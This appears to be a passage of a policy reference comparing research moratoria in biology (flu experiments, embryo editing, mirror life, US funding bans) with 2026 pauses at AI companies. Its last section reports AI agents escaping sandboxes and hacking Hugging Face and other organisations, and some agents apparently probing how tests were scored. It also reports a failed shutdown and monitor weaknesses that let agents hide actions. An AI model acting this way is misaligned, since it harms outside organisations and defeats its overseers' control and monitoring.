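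The pause lasted much longer than 60 days. The researchers ended it on January 23, 2013, saying that governments had had time to review their rules and that work could resume wherever the authorities had set the conditions for it. Scientists with American funding had to wait a few more weeks for a new US review procedure. The new American rules allowed the experiments in a BSL-3 laboratory with extra precautions, although some critics had wanted BSL-4.

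No breach of this pause is known, but few people could have broken it. To do the research, a group needed the virus, government permission to handle it, a high-containment laboratory and years of experience with flu. Most of those who had all four had signed the announcement, and they could reasonably expect to resume their work. When the pause began, Popular Science reported that most researchers thought the work had to continue afterwards.

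The field then grew to 14 laboratories by 2017. In May 2013 a Chinese team reported that hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus could spread through the air between guinea pigs. That August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and colleagues proposed similar experiments on H7N9, a bird flu that had just begun to infect people in China.

The pause thus delayed the research by a year and led to somewhat better review, but it didn't reduce the number of groups doing the work. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier published their competing estimates of the risk in 2014 and 2015, after the work had resumed. The pause would have been more useful if the researchers had made an independent estimate a condition for ending it, because the debate over the risk would then have come before the research restarted.

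### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. Editing other cells in a patient's body does not have this effect. *Governing with public engagement*, a 2024 paper, notes that a US presidential commission distinguished the two in 1982, long before either was practical.

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way of cutting DNA that scientists developed in 2012, made editing practical. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore strongly discouraged anyone from using it to make genetically altered babies. *Trust in Science* notes that the group presented Asilomar as the start of the same discussion. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

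These calls covered only pregnancies started with edited embryos. They allowed research on embryos that nobody would implant, and it continued in several countries. The forbidden act was unusually clear, but the scientific bodies soon became less firm about it. In 2017 the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable one day for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where parents had no reasonable alternative.

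In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to alter a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment did not meet the National Academies' conditions, because fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent the girls' father, who had HIV, from passing it on. Neither girl received exactly the change He had intended.

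Many people could have done what He Jiankui did, because hundreds of laboratories used CRISPR, fertility clinics handled embryos every day, and the work needed no rare material or large team. He kept the pregnancy from the public, but several foreign scientists knew about it or his plans and did not raise the alarm. Journalists found the trial in a public register only after the twins were born.

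China's rules already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, and found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

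The punishment and the outrage appear to have discouraged others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said openly that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later inherited deafness. Russian health officials called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a formal global moratorium, under which nations would agree to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period. Governments never adopted one, but a third summit in 2023 still called the practice unacceptable.

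Companies were divided over embryo editing at the start of 2026. In 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents developers of cell and gene therapies, joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium. Its members mostly treat patients' existing cells, so they would give up little, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. Meanwhile, a few American start-ups were raising money to make embryo editing safe enough to use. One of them, Preventive, had about $30 million and said it would not start a pregnancy unless its research showed that this was safe.

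Regulators had mostly kept their position. Cobb noted in September 2025 that heritable editing was illegal in most countries. American law does not forbid it outright, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through the annual spending law, from considering applications for trials. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at places where embryo editing was allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. Displacement of research to permissive countries would begin with such a search, though the search alone does not show that it has happened.

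Restraint in editing human embryos has held up better than the 2018 scandal suggests. Only three edited children are known, all from one project, after a decade in which many people had the means to produce more. The true number could be higher, since an edited child looks like any other and parents have good reason to keep quiet. Demand has also been weak, because most couples who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

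### Mirror organisms

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it, and many antibiotics would not work against it. If it could find enough food whose molecules have no left or right form, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

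Nobody can test this prediction without making something close to a mirror bacterium. Some steps in the reasoning are uncertain, particularly whether such a bacterium could grow well on the nutrients available in nature. The scientists judged the possible harm so large that nobody should build one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe, and they asked funders not to pay for work aimed at making one.

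The group thought it would take at least another decade to make a mirror bacterium, so its members were giving up an ambition rather than something they could already do. Several had worked towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped when she understood the danger. The group did not ask anyone to give up mirror-image molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

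Support for the warning has grown. Around 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting there, and Biosafety Now's *spineless again* reports that they generally agreed on a red line around mirror life. The statements published from the meeting are weaker evidence of agreement because, according to Cobb, the organisers published any statement that a tenth of those attending had endorsed. Since July 2026 the US funding ban has also covered mirror organisms.

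The remaining dispute is about the steps that come before a complete organism. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins, which drug developers want, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China who works on mirror-image molecules, has argued that the danger is distant and that broad limits would stop useful research. Some of those who signed the warning want to halt work well before anyone can assemble a cell. Allowing every intermediate step may make the final one easy enough for a single group to take.

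### Comparing the four

| Case | Groups able to defy it | Closeness of rewards | Clarity of the forbidden act | Visibility of a violation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many, and increasing | Scientific credit at once, products within a few years | Clear for the two types of experiment | Low until publication | Seven-month delay, safer methods, no known breach |
| H5N1 | A handful | Scientific credit at once, little commercial value | Fairly clear | Low until publication | One-year delay, some added review, no known breach |
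| Heritable editing | Hundreds | Fame at once, a possible market later | Very clear | Low, even after a birth | One known violator, three children, no approved use |
| Mirror organisms | None yet | A decade or more away | Clear for a living cell, disputed for earlier steps | Probably high for published steps, low for secret work | No known attempt to continue |

A small calculation shows why the number of groups and the length of a halt both matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each capable group has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the halt in any year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody breaks it is

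0.99^(groups × years).

The chance that a moratorium holds is 95 per cent for five groups over one year, which is roughly the H5N1 case. For 50 groups, it is 75 per cent over seven months but less than 1 per cent over ten years. A short moratorium can therefore hold in a crowded field where a permanent one would almost certainly fail. The longer moratorium is more likely to fail because the groups have more time in which to break it, even if they are just as trustworthy.

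The chance of a violation also depends on what people expect to gain. The scientists who paused in 1974 and 2012 expected to resume, so they gave up only some time. The mirror-life scientists gave up their goal, but it was distant, and few careers or companies depended on it. The worst compliance was at UCSF in 1977, where a rule slowed researchers who were close to a valuable product.

A clear prohibition helps because nobody can plausibly claim to have misunderstood it, but it did not stop He Jiankui. His secrecy did not last long, because he wanted fame and could get it only by announcing what he had done. Scientists who break a rule for credit usually expose themselves, but a company that sells a discreet service or an army that builds a weapon has no need to announce its work.

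The harm a single violation can do matters more than the number of violations. He Jiankui's experiment harmed or endangered three children, but other researchers' restraint was still worthwhile. If a single mirror bacterium escaped, it could make everyone else's restraint worthless. A halt on mirror-life research has been the easiest to begin, but it would also need the strictest compliance.

Four cases can't show which of these features produces success. Even if each of the four features in the table is treated as either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most four. The cases aren't independent either, since Berg and Baltimore joined both the 1974 and 2015 calls, and later organisers deliberately copied Asilomar. People also remember halts that happened better than appeals that were ignored. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, which its author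 calls very lightly researched, counts at least two cases in which scientists called a moratorium until they could meet, and several other possible ones.

There is even less evidence on long-term restraint. Two of the four halts ended within about a year, and the mirror-life warning is less than two years old, so only the moratorium on heritable editing has been tested for a decade. The 2023 letter on AI asked companies to stop improving a product they were already selling, which none of the four did.

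## What US funding bans on pathogen research achieved

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 resumed it before anyone had independently estimated the risk. When the White House stopped new federal funding in October 2014 for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, it also began a review of the experiments' risks and benefits. The White House acted because of the H5N1 experiments and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

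### The pause of 2014 to 2017

The government also asked scientists who already had grants or private money for such work to stop voluntarily. NIAID, the part of NIH that pays for most infectious disease research, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it believed the pause covered. According to later news reports, the pause affected 21 projects. NIH could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security, and it eventually let ten of the 21 continue, several of them on MERS. The other 11 stayed on hold until the pause ended in December 2017.

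There was a case for letting almost half the projects continue. MERS was killing people in the Middle East at the time, and ordinary mice do not catch it, so scientists wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. Even Lipsitch thought this work might deserve separate treatment.

The pause therefore delayed about 11 projects by three years. The government used the time to commission Gryphon's risk assessment and write rules for reviewing future proposals, which was more than the biologists' own pause had produced. But the field did not shrink, and the 14 laboratories that worked on airborne bird flu in 2017 did so while the pause was still in force.

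People still disagree about which experiments the pause covered. The EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, used NIH money for a study of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses, which help a virus attach to cells, into a bat virus called WIV1. The altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have stopped this work. Others reply that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the later review rules applied.

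U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that in mid-2016 an NIH committee privately discussed whether a Wuhan proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then allowed it to proceed. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and private doubts do not show that the decision was wrong. But the dispute shows a weakness in any rule that depends on what scientists expect an experiment to do. Researchers often run an experiment because they don't know the result, so they can honestly say they did not expect a more dangerous virus.

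### Case-by-case review

In January 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told agencies how to review risky proposals if they wanted to resume funding such work. The health department adopted its own procedure that December, which ended the pause. Under it, NIH would pick out proposals likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and a departmental panel would weigh the risks and benefits of each. No other agency set up such a procedure.

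The first approvals, made public in early 2019, allowed Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had started the dispute, to resume work on bird flu. The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, according to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*.

A short list of reviews could mean that very few proposals were dangerous, or that NIH referred very few of the dangerous ones. The panel's decisions cannot show which is true, because the relevant evidence is in the proposals NIH did not refer. NIH was also in an awkward position, since it chose which of its own projects the panel would review.

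In May 2024 OSTP replaced the existing rules with a single policy covering pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and "dual-use" research, which someone could misuse to cause harm. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed the stricter review. Universities had a year to prepare for the start date of May 6, 2025.

On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Two days later, NIH withdrew its plan for applying the policy. The New Atlantis essay *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published before the order, argues that scientists had treated a political question as a technical one and had lost the public's trust. Whether or not that is right, the 2024 policy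 was easy to discard because no law required it, and its replacement would be easy to discard for the same reason.

### Executive Order 14292 and its first year

The order directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries with inadequate oversight. It also required agencies to suspend such research in the United States until the new policy was ready. Finally, it called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered.

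NIH stopped accepting new applications for risky gain-of-function research on May 7. In June it ended the foreign projects, suspended the rest, and gave grant holders until June 30, about 13 days, to report any of their projects that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

Almost nobody was satisfied with the result. Britschgi reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in July, and that many of these projects arguably did not meet the definition and studied bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. Hardly any involved viruses. Ebright, the Rutgers microbiologist, said the list should have included dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting them.

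Ebright inferred this from what was missing from the list. But the list would have been the same if scientists sincerely thought their work fell outside the definition, or if officials had too little time to check. Whatever the reason, the halt let most of the virology continue, so it did little to reduce the danger that had prompted it.

OSTP missed its deadline of September 2, 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who advised NIH on the policy until it let him go that August, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. He said officials had argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

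### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. The new policy applies to any biological agent, including those that harm only animals or crops. It sorts research by seven possible outcomes, set out at the start of this reference, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. A footnote lists creating mirror organisms under the first outcome, an increase in an agent's harmful effects.

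| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society | Prohibited |
| Could potentially lead to one of the outcomes, with the same possible harm | Allowed only after independent review |
| Involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of "entities of concern" | Prohibited |
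| Takes place in another country with inadequate oversight and could threaten health, safety or security | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and the institution's oversight |

Serious harm can mean a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle, or lost trade in an important farm product. An outbreak of African swine fever like the one near Barcelona could therefore count, even though the virus doesn't infect people.

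Whether a project falls in the first or second row determines whether it is banned or only slowed. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The U.S. Government gives no figure for this likelihood or for the "substantial risk" that triggers the ban, so one reviewer might put the boundary at a 5 per cent chance and another at 50 per cent.

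Enforcement starts with the scientists' own written declarations. Each year the new review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. If it audited the full 25 per cent at random, an institution that filed eight false declarations would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping audit (0.75⁸). If it audited only 2 per cent, that chance would be 85 per cent.

Auditing at the full rate would also require a large staff. If scientists filed a hypothetical 20,000 negative declarations a year, the body would have to audit 5,000 of them, or about 20 every working day. A small panel of experts could not do this carefully alone.

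The penalties may deter people more than the audits do. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Grant holders must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to claims under the False Claims Act. Under that law, an institution can owe three times what the government lost, and an employee who exposes the fraud can collect a share, which gives a university's own staff a financial reason to report violations.

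### One project, step by step

Suppose a university team asks NIH to fund a study of whether seasonal flu can become resistant to a new drug. Drug developers routinely run such tests because doctors need to know how soon a treatment might stop working. Drug resistance is also one of the seven outcomes.

1. The lead scientist compares the plan with the definitions and decides that it is potentially dangerous.
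2. A committee of at least five people at the university, none with a conflict of interest, helps to write a first analysis of risks and benefits. Another university official certifies the application.
3. NIH checks the classification. If it is interested in funding the study, it requests a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan must include changes that keep the work out of the prohibited class, for example using a weakened strain.
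4. The independent body reviews the documents, if practicable within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. An emergency or national security project can get an answer within 30 days.
5. NIH decides. If it pays, the university committee checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.
6. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous, the team stops and reports it.

The first and most important decision is whether the study "seeks" resistance. If the scientist or NIH concludes that it does, and a resistant strain could seriously harm society, the ban applies. The U.S. Government says it is not prohibiting the development of essential medical products, and a footnote calls for weighing medical benefits against the possible harm. Neither statement explicitly exempts a drug-resistance test, so two universities could reasonably treat the same study differently.

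The review body is also less independent than its name suggests. Funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it can only make recommendations. Chan wants a regulator independent of funders, so this body would not satisfy her. Its annual public report could still show how often agencies receive advice against funding a project, which outsiders have had trouble learning.

### Private money and computer design

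The ban would not apply if a company paid for the same flu study. The U.S. Government concedes that changing this would take new legislation. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by Gryphon that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. That estimate covers all such research, most of which is not dangerous, so the share of dangerous work outside the ban could be much smaller or larger.

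An interagency working group is supposed to look at options for private research. On November 17, the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still describing this as a future task. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in Congress, would create a board within the executive branch to review proposed federal funding, so it would not cover private research either.

The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism, or if the computational work involves an entity of concern. This boundary is sensible for preventing accidents, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It protects less well against misuse, because a federal grant could pay for a design that a privately funded group, perhaps in another country, then builds.

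OSTP plans to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, Altman, Amodei and others had called in June 2026 for a more direct safeguard, a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA online to screen orders and keep records. Such a law would apply regardless of who funded the design, at least when the buyer needed an American supplier.

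### Too vague or too weak

Some scientists who support tighter regulation think the wording is too vague. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who thinks the policy could turn out to be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". Another critic suspected that the government meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The microbiology society also complained about the broad definitions.

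The policy's wording gives these critics some support. The policy allows potentially dangerous research after review, with a plan for reducing its risk, but its definition of such a plan adds that it is "not a plan on how to allow for" dangerous or potentially dangerous research. The drafters presumably meant that changes to the experiment must remove the danger before work starts, but a cautious university lawyer could read the sentence as banning both kinds of research.

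As of late November 2026, the University of Notre Dame was telling researchers on a compliance page that work likely to achieve any of the seven outcomes could not receive federal funding. The page left out the second half of the test, that the work must also be able to cause serious harm to society. Without that condition, the ban would cover even routine changes of host, such as adapting a harmless virus to mice. The page shows how easily a broad definition becomes broader in use, though it doesn't show how the university decides real cases or what other institutions do.

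Complaints that American rules are too weak predate the 2026 text. In September 2025 Ebright feared that the final policy would restrict research only in China and other countries of concern, although he considered the same experiments "just as dangerous" in the United States. As written, the policy also restricts research in the United States. He also objected that virologists and their funders could keep projects off the list by failing to report them. That objection still applies, because scientists make the first classification and most will never face an audit.

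Both criticisms can be true, because a vague rule can lead a cautious university to stop harmless work and a confident one to continue dangerous work. The 40 suspensions of 2025 suggest that both errors had already happened under the order's similar definition. Worked examples of permitted and forbidden experiments in the agencies' guidance would reduce both.

### Waiting for the guidance

The deadlines are counted from July 20, 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to create the review body. The list of entities of concern and the guidance for research institutions were due by November 17. Departments have until January 16, 2027, to issue their own detailed rules.

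By early December there was no public sign of the review body, the list or the guidance. Some of these may exist unannounced, since the policy requires officials to publish the list only "as appropriate". The January deadline had not passed.

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until the guidance and the review body exist. The delay therefore blocks even projects that the policy would let continue after review. A scientist whose grant NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 could wait well over a year for a procedure that is supposed to take 90 days, while a similar project that nobody flagged could continue.

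### Has the work moved elsewhere?

There is no well-documented case in which an American funding ban stopped an experiment that then went ahead with another funder or in another country. This is only weak evidence that the bans did not displace research, because such moves would be hard to detect. Private sponsors need not announce what they pay for, and foreign teams rarely explain that they took up a project because Americans had to drop it.

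Sutter suggests that the 2014 pause shifted work to Wuhan. This is the best-known possible case of a ban moving research abroad, but the known facts fit it badly. The NIH grant that paid for the disputed coronavirus research in Wuhan began in June 2014, four months before the pause. The funding continued because NIH decided that the pause did not apply to the research, and the dispute is over that classification.

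A proper test of whether a ban displaced research would follow the 11 projects that stayed on hold and look for similar experiments done elsewhere with other funding. It would also have to allow for growth that would have happened anyway. For example, foreign laboratories might publish 6 such papers in the three years before a ban and 10 during it. That increase would not be evidence of displacement if their output had already been rising just as fast before the ban.

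A temporary pause may push only a modest amount of research elsewhere. High-containment laboratories are expensive, few funders can replace NIH, and a scientist who expects the money to return may prefer to wait. A permanent ban removes that reason to wait. Cutting off foreign partners also frees them from the conditions attached to American grants, though these gave limited control over the Wuhan institute, which never handed over the laboratory notebooks NIH asked for.

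The 2026 policy could eventually produce better evidence within the United States. Institutions must report every year on dangerous research that others fund, and the agencies must pass the information to the White House. A rise in those reports after the ban would be the first direct sign that private money was replacing public money. But the government will treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so outsiders may never see the figures.

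## Containment failures and pauses at AI companies

A funding ban does little to restrain AI companies, which pay for most of their own research. Restraint has depended mainly on what the companies agree to do.

### An ignored letter and a withdrawn pledge

Tegmark and thousands of others signed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

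No leading company agreed to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he presented this as the company's own schedule and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company, xAI, the same year.

Some of the biologists who supported the moratoria of 1974 and 2012 would have to stop their own work, whereas most signatories of the 2023 AI pause letter were asking others to stop. The letter's limit of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" was also vague, because nobody could tell before training a system whether it would exceed that limit.

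In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals get ahead. But the change removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when it matters most.

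### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model got out of their sandbox and reached the internet from July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

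The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, which reviewed the agents' behaviour with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for material relevant to their test tasks, while METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

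Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's staff did not suspect their own agents until July 20, when they followed up a separate alert and found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. OpenAI told the public on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

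OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. The technical report dates them:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing OpenAI's own network. The staff on call decided that the test did not have to stop.
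- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut the system down and made repairs, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet the day after the restart. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other or why that mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The restart is the hardest decision to defend, because staff had spent only two days on repairs and already knew that the agents could take over a system.

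### Other escapes in 2026

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Its staff found the breaches by reviewing records of 141,000 test runs. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this case and several others, including one at Meta, whose model Muse hacked another company during a test conducted by an outside security firm. The table compares the cases whose dates are known.

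| Company and date | What the agents reached | Who noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 11–13 | Hugging Face and four other services | Hugging Face | 3 days for the attack, 8 for OpenAI's part in it |
| Anthropic, from April | Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | More than three months for the earliest |
| Google, May | Three companies | Not known | About four months |
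| OpenAI, summer | US government websites | OpenAI, in a review; an outside evaluator reported a further case | Weeks or months |
| OpenAI, September 20 | An outside company's chatbot | OpenAI's monitoring system | About five days |

Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. In Rasmussen's satire, a leaked virus infects the Australian government. The satire appears to allude to another incident, in which an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

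The government-website cases did little or no damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents gathered public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then, without being told to, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, said that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Transluce also described a similar attempt on a Canadian government site but did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI.

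On September 20 a model in training at OpenAI got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took over a week to recognise its own agents' attack. But an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, the agents ran their first command with full control of an outside machine only about an hour and a half after their first recorded action.

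The public list is far from complete. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of that activity may have been trivial, but OpenAI has described only a few cases publicly, so outsiders can't judge how much.

### What the companies stopped

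After these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work several times.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Other training |
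| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use with tools of its most capable models | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, from September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold on November 18 | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, from November | The first main stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research |

**OpenAI's summer pause.** OpenAI stopped all use of the research model behind the July attack. It also stopped other frontier models from running programs on its research computers. In its later account of the changes, OpenAI wrote that the extra security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

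The attack was only one reason for the summer pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also mentions early evidence that Astra, then OpenAI's next model, might reach "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Before starting its largest run, OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards on smaller runs and gather more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

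In August, Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning in response to its own incidents, in which agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

**OpenAI's September pause.** This pause began on September 20 in response to that day's escape, according to a later OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Many readers had assumed that the government-website cases caused it, because OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, within hours of disclosing those cases. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

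To test those safeguards, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on October 1. It had already removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models before the September escape, and they train on a stored copy of the web instead.

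OpenAI claimed only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. There might still be a difficult way, or an easy one that the monitors would notice.

OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then 22 days had passed, twice the length of the pause itself. OpenAI had set the condition for resuming, run the tests and judged the results itself. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards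 on its products, but they had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. On November 18 OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Withholding the model, like limiting publication of a biology experiment, can't prevent an accident inside the organisation that did the work.

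Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted time to make the model better aligned and harder to steal. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of Amodei's essay in which he denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

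Anthropic used the pause for at least some safety work. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for part of the delay.

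Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to help build more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and he said Anthropic's waiting period might lengthen over time.

### Requests for rules that bind everyone

OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In July 2026, before most of the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and several chief scientists, signed a statement with a similar request, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

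The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition, called the signatories naive about China, and asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because a person can sensibly want everyone to slow down yet oppose slowing down alone, as in the earlier example of two actors who both face a 7 per cent risk. But OpenAI and Anthropic later paused for a few weeks without any agreement, which slightly weakens the signatories' case too.

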